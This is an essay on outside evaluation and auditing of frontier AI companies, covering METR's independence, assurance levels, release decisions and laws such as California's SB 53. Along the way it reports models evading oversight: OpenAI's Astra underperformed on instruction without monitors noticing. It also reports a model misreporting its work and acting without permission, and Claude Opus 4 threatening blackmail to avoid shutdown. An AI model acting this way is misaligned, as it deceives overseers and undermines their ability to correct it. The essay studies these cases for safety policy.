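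The expectations gap is easy to find in the press. An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), attributed the November findings to "an independent monitoring group", which readers could easily take to mean a body with a standing right to inspect the company. METR had been inside the company for eleven weeks, and Anthropic could decline its requests for information. In earlier years, METR staff had disclaimed the role of auditor because people kept assuming they had it.

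### How independent METR is

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, Gyges attacked the comparison. Bank supervisors work for the government and can help send bankers to prison. METR's staff, Gyges wrote, would be spending time with their friends, or their bosses' friends, on non-profit salaries. Accountants normally have to step aside from auditing people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks those rules would probably require METR to step aside too.

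Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens for using their models, which could be worth millions of dollars in the quantities its research requires. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation METR split from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors expected this money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

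METR has disclosed several of these facts, including the research centre it shares with some employees of AI companies. For the November assessment, it reported taking no payment from Anthropic and using the free tokens mostly to analyse data. Disclosure lets readers give its conclusions less weight, but does not weaken its ties to AI companies. Gyges proposes that METR pay an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be fairly cheap and would go further than another disclosure.

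The complaint that outside reviewers have too few staff is partly out of date. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, but it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Funding can increase a reviewer's staff faster than its independence from the industry, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to review them have often worked at the companies or know people who do.

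Gyges's case is about who METR's people are. METR's own account of the four-company report is more useful evidence because it describes how dependence affected the report itself. METR left out unflattering claims and did not contest redactions. It depended on the companies for access, so cutting every financial tie between METR and Anthropic's investors would not remove that dependence.

### Cotra's case for investigating before auditing

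Cotra has a different worry, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be proved false and an agreed way to check it. Cotra argues that companies publish neither about the risk that people lose control of AI. Their claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

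Cotra therefore wants outsiders to spend less effort on verifying what companies say and more on producing evidence. Investigators would form their own hypotheses about a danger, look for creative ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Readers would have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects several benefits from this. Competitors who can rarely exchange safety information in private would learn from each other's published methods. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, could join the debate over standards. Anyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

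If people ignore this advice, the industry could end up after a few years with what Power's idea of making things auditable describes, which is tidy, verified statements about whatever was easiest to document. In Cotra's scheme the investigator chooses the question, so the company has less chance to shape it. Both writers fear agreement that evidence doesn't yet support, but Power doubted that auditors would ever need the evidence, while Cotra hopes it will eventually lead to proper standards.

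Some auditing can be done before the science matures. METR did not need a theory of how AI might escape control to notice that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", or that the company's public and private wording differed. Cotra accepts that verification is valuable, so the disagreement is mostly about what scarce evaluators should do first. Starting with the easy checks is risky because the public may mistake them for the harder ones that depend on better science.

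METR's November assessment came six weeks after Cotra published this argument and fell well short of Cotra's standard. METR formed its own hypotheses and gathered its own evidence, as Cotra recommends, but it could not show readers most of what mattered. Cotra had predicted that trade secrets would be an obstacle. If companies redact the most important investigations most heavily, evidence transparency will require something stronger than their consent.

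### Would assurance levels help?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had already proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make clearer how much an audit establishes. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party uses secure access to confidential information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

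At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier developers. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to level 2, where auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

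The proposal goes beyond the levels, and the table compares it with the objections that METR's reviews and their critics raise.

| Objection | What Brundage and colleagues propose | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are too close to the companies. | Compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. | It deals with money and careers better than with friendship. |
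| The company can end the arrangement. | Governments would require audits of the AI they buy, and clearer rules on insurance would add pressure. | Leaving would cost the company business, but only a law would make it stay. |
| Readers cannot see the evidence. | Full reports go to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. | It helps officials who can act. Outside scientists would still see a redacted version. |
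| Nobody has settled methods. | Auditors choose their own measures, and funders pay for research on the higher levels. | It concedes much of Cotra's point. An auditor would still lack an agreed standard for acceptable risk. |
| The public expects too much from a check. | Each audit states its level, and its conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop being true. | It helps careful readers most. Others may mistake the level for a safety grade. |

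The last confusion could become serious. An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a level 4 audit might show beyond doubt that a company is dangerous. A company that has undergone a level 2 audit could truthfully advertise that level without mentioning the findings.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government and the authority to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Michael Power would see another layer of auditing in a process with no natural end. But this layer could punish an evaluator for being too lenient, which METR's critics find that nobody else can do. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all come under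 this stricter oversight, helped write the proposal.

METR's November assessment had some features of level 2. It covered a whole research operation, drew on confidential data and interviews, and did not take the company's public wording at face value. But Anthropic could decline a request for data and decide which evidence the public would see. Brundage and colleagues measure assurance largely by how much the auditor can learn, so an auditor could reach a high level and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company why it was worried.

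## Whether test results changed what companies did

Outsiders can see which models a company releases, when, and with what restrictions, even when the company redacts the evidence behind those decisions. The decisions are a good test of the theories because, if companies evaluate models mainly for show, bad results should rarely lead to changes that seriously hurt their business.

### Biology in 2025

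Until the spring of 2025, AI companies generally defended a release by saying the model lacked dangerous skills in biology. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have such skills. They now relied on filters to block dangerous answers and on security to prevent theft of the models.

Anthropic acted first, in May, when it applied stronger protections, called the ASL-3 standard, to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know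 for sure this model is risky," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

A company looking for an excuse not to add safeguards could easily have used such uncertain results as one. The change was a fairly small burden, though. Anthropic had to build filters for a narrow range of weapons questions and tighten its security, but nobody has reported that this delayed the launch. Just before the security standard took effect, Anthropic also narrowed it, so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could ask for, access to the systems that process model weights.

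According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters also had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier. The Next Web reported that 133 million chats with contractors had run with the filters off. This looks like unintended policy-practice decoupling, and outsiders know of it because Anthropic told them.

The new argument is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a model can test it on biology and try to get past its filters. But to judge whether a company could stop a thief from copying the weights, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of its internal security. Alarming test results therefore pushed the companies towards claims that need what Power called "control of control".

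### Mythos and Kimi

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy dealt with weapons, automated research and misaligned models, so none obviously required a restricted release. Anthropic gave up the income from a general release and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

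Moonshot, a Chinese company, made a smaller sacrifice in October when it removed hacking material from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. Moonshot does not seem to have been following any published threshold. But it planned to release the model's weights, and after that it could neither filter requests nor withdraw the model. Changing the model itself was the only safeguard that might last, and even that might not, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

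Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until Moonshot released the weights. The cut apparently did little harm to the product. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's best model with downloadable weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on one test of realistic coding tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2.

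Moonshot acted on its test result but still released a model much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent on the hacking test. This fits Bromley and Powell's version of decoupling fairly well, because the company really did change its conduct but most of the danger remained.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

Before it tested Astra, OpenAI had defined what would count as dangerous and what it would then have to do. Under its framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also at that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

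On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers in training, so a company that wanted a convenient result could have dismissed it. OpenAI instead built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did well again, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a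 hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It also added monitoring wherever customers let the model use tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

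Even so, OpenAI had put Astra on general release by 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI alone judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It also conceded that Astra was in one respect harder to supervise than its predecessor, because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting this.

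The tests were only part of the reason for the company's caution. In its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face break-in, which the company discovered a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). The break-in probably explains most of the pause, while the tests probably explain most of the restrictions on Astra itself.

### A release that OpenAI dropped

Later in September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in time for October. The model was better than its earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, but OpenAI found in its own tests that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to proceed without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety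 systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

These tests examined the model's behavior, and no capability threshold seems to have required the decision. The case still refutes the strongest form of the critics' claim, that safety tests never stop a release.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so a cynic might suspect that OpenAI chose the timing to its advantage. A stronger objection is that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model, since customers dislike one that misleads them and oversteps its instructions. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how the company would treat a danger that fell only on people who aren't its customers. Mythos is better evidence on that point, because many customers would gladly have paid for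 its hacking skills.

### Promises that gave way

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped design the original policy, explained the decision by saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which covers the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

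Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but his account shows how a strict promise can make a test less reliable. If a bad result would force a company to stop while its rivals carried on, everyone there has a reason to interpret the result as good. Removing the promise removes some of that pressure, so Anthropic may have begun to judge its test results more honestly at a time when less depended on them. The Gujarat experiment suggests a different remedy, which is to keep the consequences but stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

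In its August risk report, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web points out that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give such people significant help and yet fall below the new threshold. A critic of the policy's constant revisions would look for a threshold that moves as the models reach it, and this change is close to that pattern. Anthropic can defend the change because "significantly help" is so vague that a good textbook might qualify, but it adopted the more demanding definition when the old one had become awkward.

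Anthropic did at least publish the old problem and the new wording in the same report. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports, but *Anthropic Risk Report* praises them for disclosing alarming things that Anthropic could have kept quiet. An external audit could also have checked the change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now demand one, but had not done so at the time of the August report.

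The company judged that it had not reached its threshold for automated research, but said that "we are less confident in this assessment", SiliconANGLE reported. Its models scored so highly on its best internal tests that the tests no longer registered improvement. A test in that state cannot trigger a safeguard, even if the company sincerely intends to act on its results.

Gallagher also describes three releases at other companies in which a framework seemed to require something that did not happen.

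| Release | What the framework said | What the company did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour. | It rated the model High, but conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. | The wording was ambiguous. The rule applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. |
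| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Google evaluates a model again after a material increase in performance. | It published no new evaluation at launch, although the model scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. | The earlier evaluations still applied, and further unpublished tests had confirmed that the model was safe. |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | xAI does not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. | It released a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, a week after publishing the rule. | The model was for coding, so the rule did not apply. |

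Google's lapse may have been a delay in publishing. A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. If so, people used a new frontier model for a week before Google published anything about its safety.

xAI's case is the plainest, and worse than its failure to publish a model card for Grok 4. The company set a number, its model exceeded the number, and the company released it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. It may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it just passed. Gallagher could catch xAI only because its rule contained a figure, which gives other companies a reason to write theirs in words.

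The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list cannot show how often companies keep their rules. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) has a similar limitation because it draws on public documents about controversies at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for oversight that stays formally in place but loses influence over decisions as competition speeds up. The term fits Karnofsky's account better than "ethics-washing" because it does not require an intention to deceive. The idea also implies that the same company will act on bad test results when it is comfortably ahead of competitors and explain them away when it is not, which would be worth testing.

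### Has an outside test ever stopped a model?

Critics of outside evaluation often say that it has never stopped or delayed a model, and the public record mostly supports them. OpenAI found the danger in Astra through its own tests. Its announcement of 7 August said only that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model later. OpenAI's staff also found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was already on sale when METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and METR expected changes to the report's text.

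Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, is the clearest example of a release that went ahead regardless of test results. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it, as their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot still published the weights on schedule, though with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, so the testers had not found an overwhelming reason to hold it back. Three months later, Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of K3's successor. The government test may have influenced this, but no public evidence connects the two.

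Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 partly because of what outside red teams found. According to the model's system card, Apollo Research had tested an early version, found that it deceived people very readily and advised against releasing it. Anthropic continued training and released a later version. Outsiders cannot tell whether, or by how much, Apollo's advice delayed the release.

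Critics could more defensibly claim that no outside evaluator is known to have stopped the release of a finished model against its developer's wishes. Evaluators can only advise, so their record so far is better evidence of their limited powers than of the quality of their tests or the seriousness of their findings.

### When alarm sells

Reports that a model can break into well-defended computers have become common, which seems to count against Power's expectation that checks would comfort people. But these reports also advertise the model. After Anthropic warned about Mythos, companies and governments around the world clamoured for access to it and to its nearest rival from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

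Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to establish how much of the alarm was justified. Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing programs that exploit them. To measure exploit-writing, Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found the model more capable than previous ones.

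The claim about finding flaws was less certain. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's credits had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, widely used software that people had already searched with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", although the practical gain in finding flaws remained unclear.

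Security professionals had been calmer than governments all along. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the reaction went beyond the evidence. Even if the alarm was partly exaggerated and good for sales, it could still be broadly correct.

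David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had made a harsher charge in 2025, that safety tests for scheming used a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the best-known example, in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said the team had closed off the model's other options one by one and had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible".

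Sacks was therefore right that shock was part of the design, though the researchers said so openly. The UK AI Security Institute report that prompted his remark criticised weak controls and exaggerated interpretations, but it recommended that the research continue with better experiments. His charge also fits Mythos poorly, because a contrived scenario can make a model look more treacherous than it would be in ordinary use but cannot give it the ability to break real software.

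Companies sometimes publish alarming results that do little to help sales because they make the company look careless or its product hard to control. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, and Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters. A company may gain a reputation for candour from such admissions, as Anthropic did with Mowshowitz, but that seems a small benefit for telling customers and regulators that a safeguard had failed.

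A company can also reassure readers after alarming them. OpenAI warned about Astra, then described it as its "most aligned model to date". In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's predecessor went after decoy targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model might also leave a decoy alone because it recognises it as one. Readers learn that the danger is real and that experts have dealt with it, and the second message reassures them in the way Power described.

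### What insiders have said

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the culture at OpenAI "is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). His main argument was that OpenAI's approach of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its protections "guarantees periodic failures", which get larger as the models get more capable. He wants something closer to the rigour of a nuclear power plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage.

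OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This may well be true, but it hardly answers Robinson's objection to a cycle of failure and improvement.

Critics see system cards as a way to reassure people, and the person who oversaw many of OpenAI's says the company was not careful enough. His reported complaint is about haste and culture, though, and he does not accuse OpenAI of faking results. He published it five days after news broke that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. His criticism is compatible with that decision, since a company can act on its tests and still rely on them too heavily.

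People who resign publicly are not typical employees, and those who stay have salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements to consider. Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between the two events, but such dismissals probably make the remaining staff more careful about what they say. Karnofsky's remark about pressure counts for more as evidence because he made it while defending Anthropic's decision.

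### Decisions that nobody outside sees

The public record leaves out most of the decisions that a test might have changed. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI had already planned a launch. If the same tests had come a month or two earlier, OpenAI might have trained the model for longer, and nobody outside the company would have known.

Suppose two companies each find serious faults in 20 unreleased models. The first publicly delays five and quietly repairs the other 15 before setting a release date. The second also publicly delays five, but releases the other 15 unchanged and leaves the bad results out of its system cards. Outsiders see five delays at each company, although the first acted on all 20 results and the second on only five.

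Secrecy can therefore hide both caution and neglect, and there is no reason to think the two cancel out. Companies have an interest in announcing their caution, which would make the publicly known cases look better than the rest. But small fixes during development are too routine to announce, and they may be the most common way tests help.

An evaluator inside a company could find out whether test results change the company's plans. Before each round of tests, the evaluator would write down the planned release date, the planned safeguards and the result that ought to change them, then count how often a bad result changed the plan. The company could publish this count without revealing anything about how its models work, so it would have little excuse for redacting it.

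## Whether voluntary testing replaced law or prepared it

When AI companies made their commitments to the White House in 2023, no American state had a law on testing frontier models for catastrophic risk. By the end of 2025 California and New York both had one, and the European Union had begun to apply its own. In those places, voluntary testing evidently did not delay binding rules for long. But the new laws leave much to the companies, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. Wagner's idea of an escape from regulation may therefore hold for how much the laws demand, even if it was wrong about whether they would come.

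### California's second attempt

California's first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He objected to its design, which singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them. He did not base the veto on a claim that companies were already doing enough. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, Newsom then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and a much narrower bill, SB 53, was meant to implement its recommendations. He signed it that September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

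In one of the findings that open *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that the major developers had already established voluntary frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. If Wagner was right, legislators should have treated the frameworks as a reason to wait, but these legislators treated them as evidence that companies could do the work and that some would not do it properly unless they had to. However, findings are a bill's official justification and can't show why each member voted for it.

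### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, what it does with its assessment results and how it uses outside evaluators.

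New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. MultiState (2025) compared the New York bill with the final version of SB 53 while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Companies that decline to sign the code must still obey the Act.

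| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and disclosures | Publish a framework and follow it. Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model. | Publish a framework. Report serious incidents within 72 hours. | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks. Under the code, send the regulator a framework and a report on each model. |
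| Who checks | The Attorney General can sue. Nobody has to verify the tests. | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, and the Attorney General can sue. | The European AI Office, which can demand documents and test models itself. |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
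| Who sets the danger threshold | The company | The company | The company, following steps in the code |

California sets no standard for the tests. According to the committee's analysis, developers have to disclose "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then comply with what they have written. In effect, a company must run a particular test only if it has promised to. A system card with the required contents satisfies the reporting rule, so companies can keep using a type of document they invented.

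Even so, a broken promise can now have legal consequences. In August 2025 xAI released a model that lied far more often than its week-old framework allowed, and it faced only criticism. A large developer that did the same in California today could face a lawsuit. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules would at least let investigators know, after an accident, that the removed material existed.

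The law holds a company to its current framework, but the company can change that framework at any time, even to weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause would apparently have satisfied that rule, since the company published its reasons. A developer whose new model was about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold first and justify the change afterwards.

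### What legislators took out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. The committee lists more than a dozen changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. They also made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

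Another change limited some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm. Under the final text, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would have no duty under this part of the law to tell California until the theft caused death or injury.

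The narrower definition can miss incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office, and that recent assessments suggest American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Nobody appears to have been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The SB 53 clause most likely to cover the case concerns models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but California's law seems to leave the reporting of most of them to the company's discretion.

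Ordinary lobbying explains these cuts at least as well as the reassuring effect of voluntary testing, which would be the explanation under Wagner's theory. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, which had one of the most developed voluntary frameworks, supported it. Amodei has since written that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

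### Do evaluations crowd out regulation?

Some campaigners for a government ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think outside evaluators have made strong laws less likely. An evaluation prevents harm only if somebody has to act on it, so the evaluators' plans depend on laws that forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. But the campaigners argue that evaluators mostly leave the work of passing those laws to others, while attracting money and talented people that could have gone to that work. Evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models also have a reason not to campaign against the company.

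The campaigners also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The campaigners say a company should therefore have to show that its work is safe before it goes ahead. Under evaluation, the company may continue until a tester shows that a particular model is dangerous, and testers admit that they can't establish that any model is safe. Each report that a model can't yet do something terrible also gives officials a reason to delay dealing with the problem.

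In the invented example given earlier, a model that passed its test still had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The company can release that model if outsiders must prove it dangerous, but probably can't if the company must prove it safe, even though the test and the result are the same. Moving the burden of proof to the company could therefore prevent more harm than a moderately better test would.

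Defenders of evaluation reply that laws now exist, and some credit evaluators with helping to pass them. They also think legislators need working methods first, since it is hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. Legislators could instead create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the methods, but that takes more political will, and the agency might be slow and ineffective. American drug law grew in stages. In 1938 Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it began requiring them to show that the drug worked, both times after a disaster.

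The new laws undercut the charge that evaluators are preparing for rules that will never arrive, but they do much less to shift the burden of proof onto developers. In California, a company doesn't have to satisfy the state that a model is safe before releasing it, and the Attorney General has to show that the company broke its own framework or misled people. The EU comes closer to what the campaigners want, because developers must assess and reduce risks whatever their frameworks promise. Anthropic also takes on some of the burden in its risk reports, though it judges its own argument.

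The history of drug regulation supports both sides. Strict rules grew out of weak ones, but the methods for testing whether drugs worked improved after the law began to demand evidence, so legislators did not have to wait for the science to mature.

It is hard to say whether evaluation has drawn people away from advocacy, because some evaluators might otherwise have become campaigners and others might have joined AI companies. Advocacy continued in California, where Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 and other AI safety groups supported it.

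### Tests that pass for standards

Evaluations might shape laws even where no legislator cites them as a reason to delay legislation. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that evaluations do this by drawing on the authority of formal technical standards, such as those for medical devices and food safety.

Companies usually adopt such standards voluntarily, so the standards need legitimacy to have any effect. That legitimacy comes partly from technical expertise and partly from the process for agreeing on them. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has rules for voting, balanced representation and handling objections. In most industries, experts agree on a standard and testers then check products against it, but AI companies and researchers release tests before anyone has agreed what counts as a good result, and people then talk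 about the tests as if they were standards.

Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs think this confusion makes tests seem neutral, makes the people who write them seem expert in the subjects tested, and makes the results seem to hold for everybody. A company that writes a test for election misinformation can appear qualified to make election policy. Because new tests appear constantly and nobody has settled which to use, the company can also choose the ones that suit it.

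Abdu and Jacobs find the same confusion in government. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although much of its work consists of evaluations. They also quote Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which he compared AI to cars and aeroplanes, described the science of testing AI as "in its infancy" and asked for money for measurement research. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei wants the research so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", and a supporter of regulation might ask for it for the same reason.

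Their examples show how people talk, but none shows that this talk led a legislator to change a bill. SB 53 is somewhat better evidence. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Where no standard exists, developers can only incorporate what the industry already does.

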